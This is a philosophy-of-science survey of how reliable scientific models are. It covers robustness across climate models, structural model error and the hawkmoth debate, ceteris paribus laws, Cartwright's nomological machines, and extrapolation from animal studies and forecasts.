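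That last step seems to be a mistake. A scientist who is unsure gives some probability to each possibility, perhaps 40 percent to the view that the cloud formula doesn't matter and both models are adequate, 40 percent to the view that the result depends on the first formula, and 20 percent to a fault in both models. These are the same numbers as in the biologist's case, so a second model that agrees again raises the probability of the first view to 67 percent. Harris has shown that users of Schupbach's account must include the adequacy of the models in what they are trying to confirm, but not that the account never applies to models with incompatible assumptions.

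Harris also describes a case in which agreement is valuable even though only one informant has good reason for his answer. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder. To put numbers on it, suppose the room holds five people, there are five equally likely suspects, and the four people who saw nothing guess at random. The probability that a particular suspect is guilty rises from 20 to 36 percent if the first person questioned names him, to 52 percent if the second does too, and to 100 percent if all five do. Harris suggests that agreement among more models might likewise make it more likely that at least one adequate model gives the result.

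But the detective knows that the witness is in the room. This corresponds to Orzack and Sober's first case, except that one of the models is known to be adequate rather than true. Parker doubted that climate scientists know this about their models, and Harris acknowledges that the argument needs such knowledge. She also questions the common assumption that a set of very different models covers more of the uncertainty. Two similar models that treat clouds differently may cover more of what matters than two very different models that treat clouds alike. In *Climate Models and Robustness Analysis*, Harris and Frigg (2022) reviewed the approaches based on independence, likelihood and explanation, and found that none was mature.

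### Agreement on overlapping claims

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* (2024), Dethier attributes the problem to the questions scientists ask rather than to the models. Dethier argues that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses being compared exclude each other, and that most open questions in climate modelling involve hypotheses that can be true together, such as overlapping ranges.

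For example, suppose ten models give climate sensitivities between 3.1 and 4.5 degrees. They all agree that the sensitivity is above 2 degrees and that it is above 3. If they share a fault that makes every figure one degree too high, the corrected figures run from 2.1 to 3.5, so the first claim still holds in every model but the second fails in some. Counting models could not have revealed which claim was safer, because all ten supported both. The same fault would not change the conclusion that doubling carbon dioxide warms the Earth, because every corrected figure is still well above zero. A scientist who wants to know whether the sensitivity exceeds 3 degrees has to estimate how large an error the models might share.

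## Structural model error and nonlinear dynamics

A fault in a forecasting program can do more damage than one that shifts every estimate by a fixed amount, because the program starts each step from the result of the previous one. An error too small to notice on Monday may grow enough to ruin the forecast for Friday. By contrast, if ten climate models share a fault that makes their estimates of the climate sensitivity one degree too high, the error stays at one degree.

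Such errors have three sources. A forecaster may start a surge program from a water level two centimetres too high, which is an error in the initial conditions. She may use the wrong value for wind drag, which is an error in a parameter. Or the equations may have the wrong form, as the shallow-water equations do where currents differ between the surface and the seabed. This third kind is structural model error, a difference in form between a model's equations and the true dynamics. No choice of parameter values removes it, although a wrong value may hide it by making the model fit past data.

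### A pond with two laws

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use a story about fish to show what a small structural error can do. Let r be the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most it can hold. An ecologist models the change from one week to the next with the logistic map,

r(next) = 4r(1 − r).

The true law is slightly different:

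r(next) = (1 − ε)4r(1 − r) + ε(16/5)r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two laws would be identical if ε were zero, and the experiment sets it to 0.1. If F stands for the ecologist's answer, 4r(1 − r), some algebra then turns the true answer into

F − 0.02F(1 − F).

The logistic map is therefore at most 0.005 too high after one step. Replacing the 4 with another number would not make it exact, because the number would have to be about 3.92 when the pond is nearly empty and 4 when it is half full.

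| Week | Logistic map from 0.200 | Logistic map from 0.201 | True law from 0.200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.931 |

Starting the logistic map at 0.201 instead of 0.200 changes its value in week 8 from 0.402 to 0.129. This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or the butterfly effect. *Structural Chaos* (Mayo-Wilson 2015) calls a system sensitive to degree Δ, where Δ is a distance that counts as large, if arbitrarily close to any state there is another state whose future differs from the first one's by more than Δ at some time. Chaos requires more than sensitivity, since repeatedly doubling a number is sensitive but not chaotic. In many chaotic systems the gap between nearby states grows exponentially, and in the logistic map a small gap doubles each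 week on average.

The true law gives 0.931 for week 8, so an ecologist's prediction would have been badly wrong even if she had counted the fish perfectly. She would have been relying on what Frigg and his co-authors call the closeness-to-goodness link, the assumption that a model close enough to the truth gives predictions close enough for the purpose.

### Forecasting the pond with probabilities

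Forecasters handle uncertain initial conditions by running a model from a set of different starting states, as they do when forecasting a hurricane's track. The question is whether this also protects them against structural error.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being who knows the laws of nature and the present state of the world and can calculate everything that follows. Frigg and colleagues give this demon two apprentices. Both can calculate as well as the demon, but their observations are imprecise. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law of the pond, while the Freshman Apprentice has only the logistic map.

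The experiment represented the apprentices' uncertainty by 1,024 starting points around the true state, and divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins. It then moved every point forward under each law. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but barely overlapped after eight. By then the Senior's forecast still reflected where the true state was, while the Freshman's gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not happen and a very low probability to the one that did.

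To check that this was not an unlucky start, the team repeated the calculation with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. They measured the difference between the Freshman's probabilities pF and the Senior's pT by the relative entropy,

S = Σ pF ln(pF/pT),

which is zero when the forecasts agree and could reach about 10.4 in this experiment. It was 8.23 for the first pair. After eight weeks, the forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and almost half had a value of 7 or more. At 7, the Freshman's probabilities exceed the true ones by a typical factor of about 1,100 in the bins he favours.

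In the original case, the two forecasts looked similar again after 16 and 32 weeks. By then both had spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern, which is little help in predicting a particular week.

### The casino

The Freshman's four-week forecasts had looked good, so he opens a casino and takes bets on them. He sets the odds by his own probabilities, so a £1 bet on a bin with a probability of 1 in 20 pays £20. Nine punters arrive with £1,000 each. In every round, each bets a tenth of his money on events whose probabilities, by the Freshman's forecast, fall in one range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. The punters know nothing that the Freshman doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their original money and two are broke.

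Frigg and colleagues then ran the casino from 2,048 different starting distributions, each time with £1 million in capital. Most went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last after 40.

Moderate errors are so expensive because the Freshman can lose far more on a bin he underrates than he gains on one he overrates. Suppose two bins each have a true probability of 10 percent, but he gives one of them 1 percent and the other 19. A £1 bet on the first pays £100 one time in ten, or £10 on average. A £1 bet on the second pays £5.26 one time in ten, or 53 pence on average. A punter who backs both therefore gets back £10.53 on average for his £2.

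As a tentative remedy, the Freshman can refuse to quote odds that imply a probability below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 only two punters still made money, with 0.1 only one did, and with 0.2 none did. His quotes are then no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. With a threshold of 0.2, if his model gives an event a 95 percent chance, he quotes 0.95 for the event and 0.2 for its opposite, which add up to 1.15. The paper concludes that model probabilities do not justify ordinary probabilistic beliefs when the model has a structural error. The casino with a threshold of 0.2 survives partly because it never pays more than £5 for £1.

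A Bayesian might instead put a probability on every possible model and average their forecasts. Frigg and his co-authors reply that nobody knows how to define the set of all possible models, or how to spread probability over it without being arbitrary. Their objection is a good reason not to expect correct probabilities from averaging, but averaging a few rival models might still be safer than relying on one.

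### Structural stability

The pond is only one example, so Frigg and colleagues looked for a general result in the mathematics of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its trajectories only a little. In 1937 Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontrjagin defined this for systems with two variables. Choose any distance, however small. If the system is structurally stable, then every sufficiently small change to the equations and their slopes gives a new system whose trajectories we can match to the old ones by a continuous deformation that moves no point further than that distance. Modern definitions drop the distance. They require only that, for every law g sufficiently near the original law f, some continuous and reversible relabelling h of the states turns one into the other:

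h(f(x)) = g(h(x)).

A pendulum without friction is not structurally stable. On a graph of its position and velocity, it traces the same closed loop forever. With any friction, however slight, it traces a spiral that ends at rest, and no continuous relabelling of the points on the graph turns a loop into a spiral.

In 1962 Mauricio Peixoto proved that structurally stable systems are dense among systems with two variables, meaning that any such system has a structurally stable one arbitrarily close to it. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this is not true in higher dimensions. Frigg and his co-authors think such results suggest that what happened to the Freshman is common among nonlinear models. Erica Thompson had named this the hawkmoth effect, after a relative of the butterfly that is better camouflaged.

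The authors expect that if the true law is structurally unstable, the forecasts of a slightly wrong model will drift away from the correct ones. They call this a plausibility assumption and know of no rigorous proof. They still think scientists should assume that a nonlinear model is not structurally stable until someone shows that it is. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, Pierre Duhem's similar "principle of stability" requires a reliable model to lead to approximately the same inference when its assumptions are only approximately true.

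### What the mathematics leaves open

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) argue in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that a law can lack structural stability and still forecast well. In the strong form of sensitive dependence, almost every nearby starting state leads to a trajectory far from the original. A law lacks structural stability if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains at least one law whose trajectories have a different shape, but those trajectories need not be far from the original ones. Structural stability guarantees that sufficiently similar laws have trajectories that stay close, and a law without it lacks only that guarantee.

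If friction slows the pendulum by a millionth of its speed each second, a swing of 10 centimetres loses only about 0.2 millimetres in an hour, so the frictionless model is very accurate for that hour. Nabergall and his co-authors use the example of the solar system, which astronomers predict accurately despite its structural instability.

They also object that topological results give no probabilities. The fractions are dense on the number line, yet a number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. So whether structurally stable systems are dense does not determine how likely a scientist's model is to be one of them. The logistic map also does not fit the standard definition of structural stability, which applies to laws that can be run backwards. Densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so one cannot tell from 0.84 which density came before.

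Structural stability would not have been enough to make the Freshman's forecasts reliable either. Suppose a point moves on a circle of circumference 1, and a law doubles its distance from a fixed mark at each step. This law is structurally stable. For example, a model that adds 0.001 at each step has the same trajectories, all shifted round the circle by 0.001. But if the model and the true system start from the same place, they are 0.001 apart after one step, 0.003 after two and 0.255 after eight.

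On this circle, forecasters can allow for the structural error by spreading their starting points widely enough. If the points cover a stretch 0.02 wide, the two forecasts spread out almost as fast as they separate, and the gap between them stays at about 5 percent of their width. If the points cover only 0.0005, the gap soon grows to almost twice the width and the forecasts no longer overlap. So the claim that structural error has no remedy comparable to the one for initial conditions is too strong here. But the remedy requires forecasters to know roughly how large the structural error is, and for real systems they often don't.

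### When are two models close?

Nabergall and colleagues also question whether the pond's two laws are close. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to a law like the logistic map keeps the largest one-step error below any chosen limit. Some models that are close in this sense therefore soon diverge from the logistic map, while others stay near it forever. Two laws can also be close in this sense but have very different slopes.

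This is right in general, but the pond's two laws also have similar slopes. The slope of the logistic map runs from 4 to −4, and the slope of the true law never differs from it by more than 0.08. Nabergall and his co-authors also plot the difference between the laws for densities from −2 to 3, where it becomes large, but density can't be negative. Their stronger objection is to ask why the errors in a weather or climate model should resemble this one. The pond example shows that a small, smooth structural error can ruin a forecast within eight steps, but not how often that happens.

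Mayo-Wilson sought a precise structural counterpart to chaos. He calls a set of models structurally mixing at a given model if, for any starting state, any region of states and any distance from the given model, however small, at every sufficiently late time some model in the set within that distance puts the system in that region. He proves that this holds if the given model is continuous and chaotic (in the sense that the states in any region eventually spread into every other region) and if the set includes every model that the data cannot distinguish from one already in it. The idea is that altering a model at a single unobserved state can shift the system very slightly, and the chaotic dynamics then amplify that shift.

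The theorem requires a very broad set of models, including some that jump abruptly at single points, so a physicist who rejects such jumps may not have to accept its conclusion. The theorem also describes what some nearby model would do, without giving a probability that the model in use is like that. Mayo-Wilson himself compares the result to the problem of induction, in which past observations are always compatible with many different futures. He doubts that structural instability is the right counterpart to chaos, partly because most definitions of structural instability constrain only one time step, whereas chaos concerns the distant future.

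### Hurricane Sandy and other real cases

Nabergall and colleagues accept that, outside mathematics, structural error can matter more than error in the initial conditions. One of their examples is Hurricane Sandy. Seven to ten days ahead, the set of runs from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted the storm's landfall on the US east coast very accurately, while the set from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction had the storm going out to sea. Two good models therefore supported opposite decisions about whether New York City should prepare, and varying the initial conditions within either model did not reveal the problem.

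Leaving out a process can have even larger effects. Viscosity plays no role in most of the air around an aeroplane, but without it the wings would produce no lift. The ozone hole depends on chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds, and a model without those reactions would never have predicted it, whatever its initial conditions. The paper adds that the dominant growth of error in weather forecasts is structural. This is a considerable concession, because its 2017 draft, *An antidote for hawkmoths*, denied that anything like the hawkmoth effect threatens weather forecasting.

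But modellers also report that most small changes, such as retuning a parameter, make little difference to a model's forecasts or its average climate. Nabergall and his co-authors conclude that scientists need evidence about particular models to establish where structural error does serious damage.

Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. They restate their thesis as a conditional, that if a model's dynamics is structurally unstable, structural error places in-principle limits on its ability to give probability forecasts that people can act on. This is narrower than the 2014 claim that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model, and it leaves open how many models are unstable. Such a limit may matter little in practice. For example, the frictionless pendulum model's forecasts eventually fail because the real pendulum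 stops, but a user who needs forecasts only for the next hour will not notice the error.

### Chaos and the precision a user needs

Much of the dispute concerns climate models. Frigg and colleagues worried about projects such as UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that included the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. Winsberg and William Goodwin objected that climate projections do not depend on today's weather because they concern long-run averages under given emissions, much as the pond has a long-run pattern whatever its starting density. But Frigg and colleagues point out that two similar laws may have different long-run patterns. A changing climate also has no fixed pattern to settle into.

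Both sides accept that people are warming the planet. The 2014 paper bases this conclusion on physics and observations. Nabergall and colleagues reply in their draft that attributing the warming to people also requires models, because nobody can observe an Earth without human emissions. A general argument against quantitative predictions from nonlinear models would therefore weaken that conclusion too, even if unintentionally.

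Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, thinks both sides have focused on the wrong property. The solar system is chaotic, but an error in a planet's position takes about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so it grows by only about 0.002 percent in a century. Newton's theory has the wrong structure, yet its error for Mercury after a century is only about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width. Conversely, a system without chaos can be unpredictable if the initial uncertainty is too large for the user's purpose.

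Dethier judges a conclusion by whether it is safe, meaning that the evidence would still support it under other assumptions that are reasonably likely to be true. A thermometer reading of −5 degrees is safer evidence of frost than a reading of −1, because the thermometer could be off by more and the temperature would still be below freezing. Dethier also gives an example from astronomy. If a planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, its acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the Sun, but if the Sun is at the centre, the acceleration is directly proportional to the distance. Seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly tell these two cases apart for a nearly circular orbit, so the shape of the orbit was poor evidence for the inverse-square law but safe evidence that the acceleration depends on distance in some way.

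Structural model error is more likely to undermine precise claims than general ones. Climate models may project a warming Earth under every plausible formula for clouds, but the temperature they give for one day in London changes with the formula. Dethier takes the hawkmoth argument to explain why local projections are imprecise and will probably remain so, and thinks that tests of particular models are much better evidence of how far to trust those models. *Climate modelling and structural stability* likewise warns that adding processes or computing power might not easily remove such limits on precision.

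### The burden of proof

Both sides accept that every climate model has structural errors, that such errors sometimes ruin forecasts, and that detailed regional projections are especially doubtful. They disagree about what to assume when nobody has shown whether a particular model is sensitive to such errors. Frigg and colleagues hold that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for quantitative prediction must argue that it is structurally stable. Nabergall and colleagues hold that neither the theorems nor the pond example justifies that demand, and that a critic needs evidence of a problem with the model in question.

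Someone who offers a probability for others to act on should have evidence that such probabilities are about right. A proof of structural stability is the wrong evidence to ask for, since the model on the circle fails although it is structurally stable, and the pendulum model forecasts well without that property. A weather service can provide evidence by checking how often it rained on the thousands of days when it forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Nobody has a comparable record for the hottest day in London in 2080, so a planner there has good reason to ask for a wide range of temperatures and to distrust exact percentages.

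## Shielded conditions and extrapolation

A planner who asks about London in 2080 has to extrapolate, or use a model outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far a regularity extends beyond those conditions. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through ceteris paribus laws, which are regularities that scientists expect to hold only if other things are equal (in Latin, "ceteris paribus") or nothing interferes.

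### False or empty

Economists say that the price of a good rises when demand for it increases and the supply stays the same. Read strictly, this is false, because a government may fix the price or the sellers may not notice the demand. The exceptions can't all be listed, since the list has no end. Adding "unless something interferes" covers them all, but it may reduce the law to the claim that the price rises unless it doesn't. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts 1999) traces this dilemma to a 1993 article by Marc Lange.

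The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two readings of "ceteris paribus." "Ceteris paribus, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely" requires other factors to stay the same, whatever they are. "Ceteris paribus, planets move in ellipses" requires other forces to be absent or negligible. The dilemma mainly threatens claims like the one about planets, because someone has to specify what must be absent.

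*Provisoes*, by the philosopher Carl Hempel (1988), raises a different problem from the dilemma Lange attributed to him. Suppose a physicist breaks a bar magnet in two and hangs the pieces close together on long threads. Based on the theory of magnetism, she expects them to swing into a straight line. They won't if there is a strong magnetic field nearby or a draught in the room, and the theory doesn't rule out draughts. Her prediction therefore needs another premise, which Hempel calls a proviso, that no factor she has left out affects the outcome in this case. She can't avoid this premise by predicting only that the pieces will probably line up, because the theory of magnetism doesn't cover how often draughts occur.

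When a prediction fails, scientists sometimes suspect that the proviso was not met. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers suspected the pull of an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Robert Millikan measured the charges on oil drops and concluded that all were multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft found smaller charges in similar experiments. Millikan suggested that dust, evaporation or a weakening battery had disturbed Ehrenhaft's drops, but nobody fully established the cause. Physicists sided with Millikan because other experiments supported his conclusion and Ehrenhaft's results were not generally reproducible. Hempel warns that a theory would lose all predictive force if scientists always blamed some unspecified disturbance. In practice, they look for disturbances that are relevant according to an accepted theory, such as friction,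 and ignore others, such as telekinesis.

Earman and Roberts stress that Hempel's provisos are conditions for applying a law to a case, not exceptions to the law. In one of Hempel's examples, two stars circle each other, and the proviso is that the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. This proviso is short and definite, and it requires no hedge in Newton's laws.

### Explaining the exceptions

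Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that a hedged law has content if every exception has an independent explanation. They compared the hedge to a cheque, which is worthless if it can't be cashed. If demand rises and the price doesn't, an economist has to point to something like a price control, and needs evidence for it besides the price itself. A runner who claims she can run a four-minute mile, and adds a new exception such as "except on this track" after each failure, doesn't meet this standard, because her only evidence for each exception is the failure itself.

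But Pietroski and Rey's condition is too permissive. Consider the claim that, ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. A rubber ball does not, and its molecular structure explains why. The same structure explains some of the ball's other properties, such as how it responds to heat, so the explanation is independent in the required sense. The claim therefore meets the condition, as Earman and Roberts point out, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Pietroski and Rey would have to add that the first property must be relevant to the second, and Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can explain this relevance without already relying on the notion of a law.

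Lange (2002) defends hedges that nobody can spell out. His example is the generalisation that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, committed fraud, showed great gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". Historians understand this hedge well enough to recognise a counterexample. Earman and Roberts worry that a scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference whenever the data were inconvenient, and outsiders have no way to detect such a change when the understanding is unwritten.

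### Whether anyone can test a hedged law

In *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) think the decisive objection to ceteris paribus laws is that nobody can test them. Suppose that, ceteris paribus, all Fs are Gs, and a scientist finds an F. She can't predict that it is a G, or even that it probably is, because something may be interfering and the law doesn't specify how often that happens. To make the prediction, she could add the premise that nothing is interfering. If she can check this premise, she can write it into the law, which then no longer needs the ceteris paribus clause. Otherwise, her prediction depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

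They also deny that fundamental physics contains hedged laws. Lange's example was that a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless somebody is hammering on its end, or it sits in a rigid casing, and so on. Earman and colleagues reply that physicists can state the condition briefly, as the absence of external stress on the bar. An engineer can even put the stress into the formula. For a bar of length L,

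ΔL/L = αΔT + σ/E,

where ΔT is the rise in temperature, α the metal's coefficient of expansion, σ the stress along the bar (positive if it pulls) and E the metal's stiffness. With typical values for steel, a one-metre bar that warms by 100 degrees grows by 1.2 millimetres if nothing touches it. If its casing pushes back with a stress of 240 million pascals, it doesn't grow at all. Casings and hammers are no longer exceptions.

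The new formula has limits too, since mild steel starts to deform permanently at a slightly higher stress. Earman and colleagues can accept this because they count such formulas as applications, which physicists derive from laws and assumptions about a particular case. On their view, the hedges belong to those assumptions. They suggest that in other sciences a hedged law is shorthand for precise findings. An oncologist who says that, ceteris paribus, smoking causes cancer is summarising findings such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and the effect of compounds in smoke on normal cells.

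Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, replies that hedged laws describe dispositions, and that physicists can test them because they have methods for dealing with disturbing factors without listing every one. Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, argues that investigators could verify or refute at least some hedged claims in the limit. Roughly, this means someone who kept collecting data would eventually settle on the right answer, though she might never know she had. Neither reply much helps someone who must rely on a model next year. A list of the conditions in which people have tested the model would be more useful to her than an assurance that it holds, other things being equal.

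### Nomological machines

Nancy Cartwright thinks regularities are rare because the conditions for them are rare. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she describes a nomological machine as a stable enough arrangement of parts with stable capacities that produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly in a stable enough environment. Most such machines also need shielding from outside disturbances. The solar system is an unusual case of a natural nomological machine, and laboratories contain many artificial ones. Outside these machines, she thinks, scientists know only what things have the capacity to do. A magnet has the capacity to attract steel, but what happens to a nearby paper clip depends on everything else acting on the clip.

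One of Cartwright's examples is Gravity Probe B, a satellite experiment. General relativity implies that the axis of a spinning gyroscope in orbit slowly changes direction. To measure this, physicists made quartz gyroscopes with a thin, even coating, put them in a very cold container and tried to remove every other cause of turning. Cartwright argues that they could generalise from this peculiar device only by assuming that the relativistic effect has a stable capacity, which acts undisturbed once everything else is gone. Earman and colleagues answer that knowledge of regularities would do equally well, since the physicists knew which forces twist a gyroscope and could design the satellite to keep those forces close to zero.

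On either account, the physicists had to assume that they had thought of everything that could affect the gyroscopes, but they had not anticipated electrical patches on the gyroscopes and their housings. These patches twisted the gyroscopes, and the team spent years correcting for it. In the 2011 results, the measurement of the smaller of the two predicted effects agreed with relativity, but its uncertainty was 19 percent instead of the roughly 1 percent the team had hoped for.

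### The banknote in the square

Cartwright's best-known example, which she takes from Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle, has no shielding. The wind carries off a thousand-dollar bill in St Stephen's Square in Vienna, and a physicist has to predict where it will land. Cartwright accepts that mechanics has a model for the Earth's pull on the bill, but doubts that it has one for the wind. Fluid dynamics may provide something useful, but she sees no reason to assume that anyone could translate it into the forces of mechanics. In her view, the success of Newton's second law with planets and cannonballs supports the law only in situations that fit one of the models mechanics provides.

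A breeze of 5 metres per second can push on the flat side of a one-gram banknote with a force about 19 times the note's weight. On a pound coin, the force is less than a tenth of the coin's weight. A physicist who ignores the wind can therefore predict roughly where the coin will land, but not where the note will.

Cartwright's opponents, whom she calls fundamentalists, hold that the laws of mechanics apply to the note exactly as they apply to the coin. Air molecules hit the note, and it accelerates in proportion to the total force on it. In their view, nobody can predict where it will land, but only because nobody can measure every gust or do the calculation. Earman and colleagues make a related point about Cartwright's earlier work. If an equation leaves out a force and gets the motion wrong, the fault lies in the false assumption that the force was absent, because no law required that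 assumption.

The fundamentalists have the better case about the laws. Engineers have measured the force of air on plates, wings and falling cards, and have found no sign that mechanics stops applying when the air is turbulent. Cartwright could answer that a wind tunnel is shielded and the square is not, but she would need a reason to expect a difference, since the air in both consists of the same kinds of molecules. The dispute matters little to a forecaster, however. Even if the laws hold in the square, the forecaster has no usable model of it, and success with coins is no evidence that she can predict where banknotes go.

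### Invariance

James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock take the middle position that a generalization can be useful for explanation and prediction without being universal. It has to be invariant, meaning that it still holds under some range of interventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention on a quantity X changes X directly and affects other things only through X. Suppose a spring stretches by 2 centimetres for each newton of pull, up to 10 newtons, and then bends out of shape. The formula holds for any pull an engineer chooses between 0 and 10 newtons, and she can check this without adding a clause such as "if nothing interferes". The relation between a barometer's needle and storms does not hold under intervention, because the needle falls before a storm but pushing it down does not cause one.

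Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalization that holds under more interventions is a better guide than one that holds under fewer. To count as invariant at all, a formula need only hold for two values of X that interventions bring about. Lange objects that this is too weak to separate laws from accidents. The formula may also fail when background conditions change, for example if the spring gets very hot. Woodward leaves it to each science to decide which changes matter. Economists want their generalizations to hold when prices change and when people learn new information, but they generally don't mind if a generalization would fail after brain surgery that made a selfish buyer generous.

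This replaces "other things being equal" with a range people can test. But an engineer who has tested a spring up to 10 newtons needs some other reason to trust the formula at 15.

### The extrapolator's circle

Randomised experiments have the same limitation. Assigning people to a treatment at random balances the other influences on the outcome between the groups, apart from chance, so researchers can learn the treatment's effect without knowing what those influences are. Strictly, though, they learn the effect only in the population they sampled.

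Toxicologists test poisons on rats to learn how they affect people. To trust the result, a toxicologist has to know that the poison works in people much as it does in rats. But if she already knew how it works in people, she wouldn't need the experiment. Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), and he proposes a way out called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps by which the cause produces its effect in the animal. Then they compare the animal with people only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. If any difference at an early step would show up at a later one, they need to compare only the later step.

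His main case is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer in rats at doses that do mice little harm, so rat and mouse studies point to opposite conclusions about people. Studying people directly was difficult because many who eat contaminated food also carry hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. In rats, mice and people, liver enzymes turn some aflatoxin into a reactive compound that binds to DNA, while other enzymes make the compound harmless before it can bind. Mice are much better at making it harmless.

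Suppose that rats and mice both turn half of a dose into the reactive compound, and that rats then neutralise 80 percent of it and mice 99 percent. That leaves 10 percent of the dose to damage DNA in rats and 0.5 percent in mice, so rats suffer 20 times the damage. The amount of the compound bound to DNA depends on both how much is produced and how much is neutralised, so it is a useful measure for comparing species. Researchers can measure it in human liver cells without knowing how many people get cancer from aflatoxin. Steel concludes from such evidence that people resemble rats more than mice in the relevant respects, so rats are the better guide.

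The comparison escapes the circle only if the researchers have the mechanism right. If aflatoxin also caused cancer by a route that left no mark on DNA, they would miss any difference between the species in that route. Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and that mechanisms can behave unexpectedly. In the 1980s, for example, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

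Even knowing the correct mechanism may not be enough to predict the size of an effect. A training scheme may raise the wages of a few hundred trainees in a trial, then raise wages much less when extended to a whole country, because the new trainees compete for the same jobs. Steel's method is still better than assuming that rats and people are alike, because it replaces one large assumption about the outcome with smaller ones about steps in the mechanism, some of which researchers can check.

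### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith 2019) warns against a different shortcut, which is to treat the share of simulation runs in which something happens as its probability in the real world. Thompson and Smith describe people who do this as staying in model-land, an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. An event the program cannot produce appears in no run, so in model-land its probability is zero. They call such events Big Surprises when they turn out to matter, and say they are much too frequent in meteorology, geology and economics. They partly blame the hawkmoth effect.

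Forecasting tasks can be divided into two kinds. In a weather-like task, forecasters make the same sort of prediction repeatedly and soon see the outcome, so they can measure how reliable the model is in each season and at each forecast range. In a climate-like task, the outcome arrives too late to help with the decision, or the conditions have never occurred before.

Thompson and Smith worked on a weather-like task with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reasonably reliable several days ahead, which leaves time to protect vulnerable people. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect forecasts that far ahead to have almost no useful information. The organisations should ignore those forecasts and decide on other grounds, rather than waste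 time on a poor forecast because it is the best available.

For a climate-like task, they recommend expert judgement about how the model relates to reality, citing an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate models gave a range for the global temperature in 2100 that contained 90 percent of the simulated outcomes. The panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside that range. The chance of an outcome outside the range therefore rises from 10 percent to about 33 percent. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the real temperature would have to be 1.7 times as wide. The panel called an outcome inside the original range "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66 percent, so two-thirds is the lowest probability consistent with its judgement.

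The same model can be used for both kinds of task. Forecasters can test a storm surge model against ordinary storms every year, but forecasting a storm stronger than any on record is like projecting climate, even if the storm is only a day away, because there are no comparable cases to test against. Good results on ordinary storms are indirect evidence, and they support the forecast only to the extent that the same processes drive the surge in the stronger storm.

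### Evidence about unprecedented conditions

Knowledge of mechanisms can show which parts of a model are likely to fail. The conservation of mass will hold in the strongest hurricane, but the drag formula may not. In 1981 William Large and Stephen Pond published a widely used formula for the drag of wind on the sea, in which the drag coefficient, in thousandths, is

0.49 + 0.065U

for wind speeds U between 11 and 25 metres per second. At 50 metres per second it would give 3.7. But in 2003 Mark Powell and colleagues analysed readings from instruments that aircraft had dropped into hurricanes, and found that the drag coefficient stops rising at about hurricane force, or 33 metres per second. If it stays at the 2.6 that the formula gives for that speed, a surge model that extended the formula to 50 metres per second would overstate the wind's drag by about 40 percent. A good record in winds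 below 25 metres per second could not have revealed this. Someone who knew that the formula summarised measurements, and had no deeper theory behind it, would have had a reason to look.

Testing a model under varied conditions helps because a model that succeeds in very different situations is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen and colleagues used a climate model to predict that the Earth would cool by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did. The eruption created unusual conditions for a test because it changed the flow of energy into the climate suddenly and by a large amount. But the cooling faded within a few years, so the test revealed little about the slow warming of the deep ocean. Thompson and Smith also recommend testing how well a model can follow the past. They caution that past data can easily show that a model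 is inadequate but can do less to show that it is adequate.

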